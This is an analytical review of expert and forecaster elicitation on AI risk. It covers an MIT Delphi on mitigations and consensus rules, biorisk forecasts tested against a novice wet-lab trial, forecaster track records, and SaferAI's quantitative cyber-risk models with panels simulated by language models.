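| Risk | Current practices continue | "Pragmatic mitigations" | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
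| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, including harm to AI systems that might be sentient, which the researchers left out of their charts because panellists had understood the question in different ways.

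The researchers did not tell the panel what the mitigations were. The scenario described them only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI" that organisations and governments would make. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor panellists' answers without meaning much to them. They accept that panellists may have imagined different packages of policies.

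The comments show how different the measures were that panellists had in mind. For dangerous capabilities, one panellist imagined controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. Another, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third assumed that the measures would deal with safety but not with competition law, and so would do little about the concentration of power. A fourth objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't let cost decide how safe to be.

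Suppose three panellists each start at 20%. One imagines voluntary testing and answers 18%, another imagines compulsory testing with outside audits and answers 12%, and the third imagines a ban on larger models and answers 6%. The mean falls by eight points, to 12%, but this is not an estimate of the effect of testing, audits or a ban, because each panellist had a different policy in mind. The mean happens to match the answer for compulsory testing, but the other two panellists might have given quite different answers if they had considered that policy.

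Higher risks can also fall by more percentage points. If every risk dropped by 45%, a 20% risk would fall by nine points and a 10% risk by only four and a half. An official who ranked the falls in points would conclude that safeguards work better against the larger risk, even though they had the same proportional effect on both. Saeri and colleagues raise this possibility, but also suggest that panellists may have thought the larger risks easier to reduce, or may have known of work already under way. They say their study design cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

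The similarity of the falls is a further reason for caution. Average severity dropped by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, which ranged from toxic content to environmental damage and an arms race between developers. It would be surprising if realistic policies helped about equally with all of these. A simpler explanation is that people took a little off each rating because, in the scenario, somebody was trying to help. One panellist who noticed a shift of about five points suspected something similar, and wondered how much bias went into choosing "a round number like 5-10%".

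The drop was statistically significant for all 24 risks (p < 0.001). But each panellist rated both scenarios, and the second was defined as including more effort to reduce harm. Hardly anyone would expect extra effort to make things worse, so the result is mostly evidence that panellists understood the instructions.

The researchers acknowledge this limit, writing that they did not ask which measures would work, which ones governments should adopt or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They are less careful on their public website, where MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* describes a chart with lines "illustrating how interventions could shift risk levels", and another that ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their severity. Anyone who used that ranking to set a budget would be relying on effects that the panel never attributed to any particular measure.

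Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi on how effective and practical individual safeguards are. It could use the same scale but randomly assign half the experts on each risk to a scenario with compulsory outside testing and the other half to one with compulsory incident reporting, each described in a paragraph. The difference between the two groups' ratings would still be a matter of opinion, but it would concern policies a government could adopt.

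### When a panel counts as agreeing

The study applied a consensus threshold to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a scale from 1 to 5. According to the methods section, at least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. The supplement gives the second condition as more than 50%, and its chart captions omit that condition.

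Two invented panels of 20 people, asked how responsible AI companies are for a certain risk, show why the details matter.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 13, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 11, 6 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |
| Answers within one point of the median | 100% | 100% |
| Answers on the median | 65% | 55% |
| Answers of 4 or 5 | 20% | 85% |
| **Rule in the methods section (over 60% on the median)** | Consensus | No consensus |
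| **Rule in the supplement (over 50% on the median)** | Consensus | Consensus |
| **At least 75% answer 4 or 5** | No consensus | Consensus |

The last rule, like those most health researchers use, requires a fixed percentage of the panel to endorse a statement. It measures whether panelists agree *that companies are responsible*, while the MIT rule measures whether they agree with one another, even if they only agree on "moderately". Both measures are sensible, but depending on which one it used, a newspaper could report from the same ratings that experts agree about Panel A and disagree about Panel B, or the reverse.

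The choice of rule also affects one of the study's findings. When experts rated how vulnerable different groups are, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But 5 is the top of the scale, so a median of 5 requires more than half of the panel to answer 5. Such a rating automatically meets the supplement's second condition and comes close to meeting the stricter one, whereas answers around a median of 3 can spread out on both sides.

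The 90% condition has the opposite effect, making consensus harder to reach at the top of the scale. Only answers of 4 and 5 are close enough to a median of 5, while answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all close enough to a median of 3. If the researchers used only this condition, as the captions suggest, the high rate of consensus at the top is more impressive. The finding may well be right, but how much of it results from the arithmetic depends on which definition of consensus they used.

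The three versions look more like a drafting slip than an attempt to find a favourable rule. But organisers who have not committed themselves to a definition of consensus can try several on the finished data and publish the one that yields the most agreement, or the least. Some may do this deliberately, while others may persuade themselves that the rule with the tidiest result is the natural one. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), two of whom later worked on RAND's guidance for Delphi panels, warned of the problem in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining for and selective reporting of consensus in Delphi studies*.

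Researchers can fix this by registering their rule for consensus before the first round and reporting it in full. Under two guidelines published in 2024, ACCORD for consensus methods in biomedicine and DELPHISTAR for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, researchers should explain how they defined consensus. Following a reporting guideline can't make a panel accurate. An official who reads that a panel agreed on a safeguard can also ask how many people gave each answer, and then apply any rule she likes.

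The researchers set no consensus threshold for the severity ratings because they judged that standard rules don't suit answers spread over five levels. This was a good decision, since a consensus label would have hidden the wide differences over the chance of catastrophe. The study's most famous numbers are therefore averages on which the panel neither reached nor claimed consensus.

### Delphis that reported disagreement

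Other organisers have treated disagreement as a result. Bernd Stahl and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, used a Delphi to identify the most pressing ethical problems with AI and the best ways to address them. They found no clear consensus on what should come first. A looser threshold for consensus might have produced a list of top priorities, which policymakers would probably have found more convenient, but it would have misled them about how settled the matter was.

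*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a policy Delphi, the kind that Turoff designed to bring out opposing views. It asked policymakers, researchers and non-governmental organisations about the future of AI governance in Europe in two rounds in mid-2024. The panellists held diverse views, but they agreed that the success of AI regulation over time would probably depend more on how well governments implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope.

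Agreement is somewhat more persuasive in a study designed to bring out differences than in one designed to reach consensus, because the organisers had less reason to push for it. The experts' shared view is still an untested opinion about cause and effect. If they are right that execution and oversight matter most, the 2024 survey of safeguards has a weakness, because its respondents had to assume good execution and competent oversight.

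The policy Delphi also separated what panellists wanted from what they expected. For example, they favoured greater citizen participation but thought it less probable and less feasible than other directions. The MIT study's phrase "pragmatic mitigations" combined these judgments, so a panellist who estimated a small reduction in risk might have thought the available safeguards were weak, or that governments would never adopt strong ones.

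Disagreements about responsibility in the MIT study are similarly ambiguous. The researchers defined responsibility as combining obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. The panellist who compared regulators to judges was thinking about who causes the harm. Another, writing about AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, raised their rating of regulators to "highly responsible" because only regulators can set binding standards. These two views don't contradict each other, and further rounds of feedback would not have produced agreement. Saeri and colleagues recognise that much of this disagreement is about values, which more data would not resolve. Separate ratings for who causes a risk, who can reduce it and who ought to pay would have shown how much of the disagreement was real.

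## Forecasts of AI biological risk, and the trial that tested the forecasters

The MIT panellists had to guess what "pragmatic mitigations" meant. A year earlier, Williams, Righetti and colleagues had named specific safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They asked 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how likely this would be if AI had gained certain abilities, or if companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards.

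The 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, according to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. Twenty-seven of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

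| World in 2028 | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep their best models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is a law requiring companies that make synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

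### What a conditional forecast adds

Unlike the agreement ratings in the 2024 survey, these answers show how large an effect the experts expect. The fall of 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%, means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, which an official can compare with the cost of checking orders. The official also knows that the estimate is for a world where AI has already made it far easier to build a virus.

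The headline figures cover both safeguards together, so they don't show how much each contributes. Checking orders would also catch people who never use AI, so part of the fall may be a reduction in the risk that existed before AI.

Comparing medians can mislead too. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.2%, 1.25% and 5% without the safeguards and, in the same order, at 0.2%, 1.2% and 0.4% with them. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, just as in the study, but the first two experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. To rule this out, a reader would need to see how far each expert's estimate fell.

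A conditional forecast can also differ from a causal one. Alexander (2026) gives the example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats, even if electing them does no harm. Similarly, if governments would make screening compulsory only after terrorists had nearly succeeded, a forecaster who hears that screening is compulsory should conclude that the world is more dangerous. Her answer will then understate how much screening helps. Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by specifying what AI could do before adding the safeguards, but a forecaster could still wonder what had prompted the law.

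Nobody can check the estimates by waiting, because even 300 years without an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.25% by only about 18 to one. Only one of the imagined scenarios can happen, so the forecasts for the others can never be tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that groups of human experts disagree on such questions, so their estimates are an uncertain baseline for judging those of language models.

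### A capability that arrived early

Williams and colleagues were able to test one of the study's forecasts. The forecasters had estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most thought it would happen after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the comparison, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

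This was alarming by the panel's own estimates, since the median expert had put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level by early 2026. An official who trusted that conditional forecast should have raised her estimate fivefold, from 0.3%. But when a separate survey later in 2025 asked forecasters about a very similar event, their median was again 0.3%. They may not have heard about the test result, or they may have doubted that an AI with a high score on a written test could help anyone in a laboratory.

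### The laboratory trial

A trial in the summer of 2025 made it possible to test that doubt. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and no instructions. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus is naturally unable to replicate by itself.

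The trial measured the danger with the companies' safety filters off, so it did not test the filters. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial.

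The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller steps. It had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of 22 monitored steps, more of its members got through. The step comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people went through the steps in order, so a few able participants could put their group ahead at most of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4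 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The tasks were harder than they expected and far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

AI has helped novices much more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with access to AI were about four times as accurate as people without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory can't tell when a model's answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experts who judge a technology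 without using it may be in a similar position to the participants without AI.

### What the forecasters had expected

Seventy-seven people predicted the trial's results before anyone knew them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These were their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

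| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least accurate, although the virologists knew the most about the work. Knowing the field also did not make oncologists accurate when they tried to forecast cancer trials.

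The statistical support for this ranking is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the difference in their forecasts for the AI group had a *p*-value of 0.065. When they compared superforecasters with all the domain experts, the *p*-values were 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group, so chance could easily explain both differences. Their tests compare means, whereas the table reports medians, which may be why the large gap between medians isn't matched by stronger statistical evidence. They also resampled the forecasters at random many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call the ordering "robust", which seems too strong because up to a quarter of the draws may have changed it. They also caution that a single noisy result can't settle whether forecasting skill beats subject knowledge.

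So few novices succeeded that the trial's figures are uncertain. By a standard calculation, the success rate among similar novices could be as high as about 13% with AI and 15% without it. The overall forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high, but the forecast of 12% for the internet group may have been about right. The virologists overestimated both groups' success rates.

It is harder to say whether the forecasters exaggerated the *proportional* benefit of AI. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply a novice's chances of success by 2.25, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2 and the virologists' only 1.33. All three are within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists made the worst forecasts of the success rates, but they expected the smallest proportional gain and may have been closest to the truth about it. Their main mistake was misjudging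 how hard the work is for a beginner.

The experts whom the trial's designers consulted did not always overrate novices, though someone who has done a procedure for twenty years can easily forget how many ways there are to spoil it. Even without AI, novices were much better at keeping human cells alive through several generations than the designers had anticipated. The designers had expected this task to depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor.

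### Learning or herding

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and surveyed them again. They also asked them to reconsider the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 replied. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

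In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second. Parry and colleagues suggest that the forecasters agreed more because they had seen the result and one another's predictions, but the survey can't show which of the two was responsible.

There is a good case that the forecasters were learning. They had received a measured outcome, which Dalkey's students never did. It gave people who had feared that AI would turn novices into virologists a clear reason to worry less, and nearly three times as many forecasters lowered their estimates as raised them.

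But somebody who had put the risk at 0.005% had little reason to raise it after reading that AI helped less than expected. If the range narrowed from below as well as from above, the trial can hardly explain why the low estimates rose. Herding could, although some of the nine forecasters who raised their estimates may have been reacting to three months of further progress in AI. Part of the narrowing may also be arithmetic. If everyone cut their estimate by a third, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts would shrink by a third in percentage points, but the highest would still be the same multiple of the lowest. The twelve people who did not return may also have held unusual views, in which case their absence could have narrowed the range.

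The forecasts for a repeat of the trial are more suspicious. When asked what share of novices with AI would succeed in 2026, half of the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result in that range. The forecasters had just learned that the 2025 figure could easily have been several percentage points higher or lower by chance, and the models were improving fast. Such close agreement suggests that most of them started from the published result and added a little.

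In the first survey, Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates of the risk would change if the trial came out in various ways. The answers could help to separate learning from herding. A forecaster who said beforehand that a null result would move her from 1% to 0.5%, and then moved there, was following her own reasoning. If she had instead said she would stay at 1%, but moved to 0.3% after seeing that everyone else was there, she was probably herding.

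### Four months of argument

Forecasters do not always converge after seeing each other's forecasts. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts to predict catastrophes from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first discussed the questions within their own group and could then revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted another set of forecasts.

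The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Since exposure to other people's opinions had so little effect in that tournament, there is some reason to think that the trial result caused the convergence in the later survey. The comparison is loose, because the tournament, unlike the survey, had two camps with something to defend.

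Karger and colleagues think that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which supports this view. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, on the grounds that nothing better exists. That may be true, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts only 14 biological-risk experts among the 80 domain experts. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers had also recruited experts partly because they studied catastrophic risks, so biologists who think such risks are negligible had little chance of being asked.

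By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than members of the public. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But the medians did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did worse than one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such formulas.

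The equal scores hide a difference in style. These are three of the tournament's questions and one from the laboratory trial.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
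| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Novices with AI who complete the laboratory tasks | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

In every row, the superforecasters expected less of the new technology than the experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen, carbon capture and the laboratory trial, but less accurate on mathematics. Their success with the trial may therefore owe more to a habit of expecting little change than to insight into how novices learn. That habit helps on most subjects but makes forecasts of AI capabilities less accurate. Across the Olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%.

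In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore give an organiser no basis for weighting participants' long-run warnings by that accuracy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the same institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel, which gives forecasters more outcomes to learn from. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. The panel includes over 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

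Some forecasts were out of date almost as soon as the panel made them. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was nearly five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A reader pointed out there that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each was worth nearly seven points.

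In the spring of 2026, the panel estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compared many such forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, along with the public, had been the most cautious. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The misses were even larger in mathematics. According to Alexander, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. OpenAI published a solution to one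 in September.

Not every forecast fits Todd's argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right or fairly close on four tests of AI ability and 20 points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skill. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

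The panellists have begun to adjust their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their forecasts from mid-2025 and spring 2026 of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale goes up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Nine months of news about AI brought the two groups closer on this question, whereas four months of debate had barely changed their views on extinction.

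### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters of biological risk expected AI to take much longer to do well on virology tests than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. The same people did not make all of these forecasts, and the second finding comes from one small trial of models that are now well over a year old. Experts do not always overrate AI's practical effects, since they also underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The two errors still matter for the safeguards study, because its estimates depend on both kinds of judgment.

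Williams and colleagues' experts gave nearly the same risk for AI that matches virologists on a test (1.5%) as for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%). They seem to have treated matching virologists on the test as a sign that AI could help non-experts to roughly that extent. By the summer of 2025, AI had matched virologists on the test, but only about 5% of novices using it could finish a simpler set of tasks.

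Two such errors can cancel out and leave an overall forecast that looks sensible. Suppose a panel thinks AI has a 20% chance of passing a virology test next year, and that passing would add one percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic. The panel therefore expects AI to add 0.2 points. If AI is in fact certain to pass but passing adds only 0.2 points, the panel's total is exactly right. But an official who relied on the panel's reasoning would conclude that a perfect filter on virology questions, applied to a model that has passed the test, removes a full point of risk, which is five times the true figure.

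Checks on orders for genetic material depend less on this reasoning because they apply to anyone who places an order, with or without AI. An official could also test parts of both safeguards now, by having inspectors place harmless test orders and count how many the companies flag, and by hiring attackers to try to get past the filters. One of the designers of the Active Site trial, writing in METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year. A version that gave one group of novices filtered models and another group unfiltered ones would measure the filter's effect, and the same 77 forecasters could predict the result first.

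## Cyber-risk panels of people and of language models

The experts who forecast epidemics had to combine many judgments in one number, such as how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how likely each attempt was to succeed. Risk modellers instead split a harm into steps, ask a panel about each step and multiply the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, set out a way to do this for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They have tried it mainly on cyberattacks.

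In their method, the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack is

*L* = *N* × *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attempts each makes in a year and *D* the damage from a successful attack. Each *p* is the probability of completing one step, given that the earlier steps worked. In the invented example below, 20 criminal groups make 50 attempts each, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000.

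| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successes per year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | $20 million |
| AI helps with step 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 150 | $30 million |
| The same AI, with a filter that stops 70% of the groups | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 115 | $23 million |

The filter changes only the chance of completing step 1. The 30% of groups that get past the filter complete the step 60% of the time, and the other 70% complete it 40% of the time, as they would without AI. The average is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the filter prevents $7 million of the $10 million that AI adds. An official who doubts this can see that the 70% is the figure to challenge, and could replace it with the result of a test.

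SaferAI's researchers have not yet used their method this way. In their main cyber study, they assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined attackers can still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest that later versions could multiply by the probability that attackers get past the safeguards. Only the harm that AI adds should be multiplied by this probability. Multiplying the whole $30 million by 0.3 would give $9 million, which is less than criminals would steal without any AI.

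### The pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the approach on a single step, whether a criminal group manages to create and deploy malicious software. Of the 20 cybersecurity experts they invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers set aside two of those seven because they had misread what was asked, which left only five people's answers for the three hardest tasks.

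The organisers told the experts that a group without AI succeeds 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then looked at five hacking exercises in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI that could solve exercises up to that level. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

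For the easiest exercise, all seven final answers lay between 25.5% and 30%. Everyone had started from the same 25%, so this close agreement is no evidence that 25% was right. On the harder exercises, the two discussion groups settled on different answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hardest exercise, before discussion | 40, 55, 60% | 32, 35% |
| Second-hardest exercise, after discussion | 55, 60, 60% | 33, 33% |
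| Hardest exercise, after discussion | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% |

On the second-hardest exercise, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. An organiser who had run only one group would have reported close agreement, but the agreed figure would have depended on which group they ran. The five answers for the hardest exercise average 58%, although nobody answered between 38% and 70%.

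The groups differed over what success at an exercise means for real attacks. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real attacks are messy. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind would not settle the matter, and that researchers should measure the step itself, for example in trials with and without AI. They defend their small sample by citing Akins and colleagues' bootstrap study of 23 patient-safety experts, but resampling Group A's answers would never have produced Group B's.

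### Nine experts and fifty estimates

The main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It presents risk models of nine kinds of attack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part, a group the researchers call a convenience sample. These nine worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so an expert could be asked for 50 estimates. Experts had to give a range and a reason for each estimate, in two rounds of the IDEA protocol.

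The task demands a lot of experts, and some answers look careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the supplied baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Experts also left 13% of the reasons blank.

Small errors matter more here than in an ordinary survey, because the researchers multiply the answers. Suppose a panel's estimate of each of the ten factors is 20% too high. Few people would object to an error of that size in any one of them, but the total is too high by a factor of

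1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

If five of the ten factors are 20% too high and five are 20% too low, their product is only 18% too low. Unrelated errors partly cancel in this way, so if each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.2, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.2 to the power √10, or 1.8. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and a panel that overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. Adding experts who share that view won't help.

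Panellists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The quantities are also the factors most likely to change when someone adds a safeguard. If the groups in the invented example respond to the filter by making 60 attempts each rather than 50, the yearly loss is $27.6 million, so the filter prevents $2.4 million in losses instead of $7 million. The researchers treat the factors as independent, so their estimates leave out reactions like this.

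A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's short account of the project, thought this was a serious flaw because criminals attack more when attacks pay, and companies spend more on defence when they lose money. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, since they can allow for such reactions in their heads. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and make everyone more likely to have the same scenario in mind. It cited older studies in which splitting a question improved the estimates, but conceded that multiplying the answers might cancel out the improvement. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches.

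The commenter also pointed out that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combine the steps. A report that gives only the agreed steps would hide this disagreement and present a form of consensus manufactured by the choice of questions. Asking the same panel for both the steps and the total would reveal the disagreement with little extra work.

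Some evidence suggests that experts notice bad inputs. Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and he could be expected to catch only figures that conflicted with what he already believed.

### Language models as panellists

The researchers had no human panel for the other eight scenarios, so they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. When they tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities enlarges such gaps, since halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. The human panel's estimate of how much AI adds to the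 total loss could be ten times as high as the simulated panel's, or higher. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer the strongest models. Across their three sets of hacking tasks, the correlation between the panels' estimates and AI agents' true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was also small, so the panels' best guesses were good. Correlation alone would not show this, because a panel that was always 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1.

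The test was easier than the correlations suggest. One of the three sets mixed finding, exploiting and repairing security flaws, and agents were far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so a panel could score well just by knowing that. Within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71. On another set, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent in the briefing. A panel faces the same situation when it judges safeguards for the next generation of AI. The panellists' ranges often missed the true rate, so an official would be wise to give more weight to their best guesses than to their stated uncertainty.

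### Five personas and one model

Lorenz and Fritz checked whether a panel of five personas gives five different opinions. On the ransomware questions, they measured how much answers differed when they changed the persona and when they changed the underlying model.

| Average difference per question | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
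| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After one round of feedback, five expert personas run on one language model were almost unanimous, but the same five personas run on another company's model still differed from that panel by more than four points. In another test, the researchers replaced the specialists with five identical forecasters, and the panel's average moved by only two or three points. The panels' answers therefore depended mostly on the model and very little on the personas.

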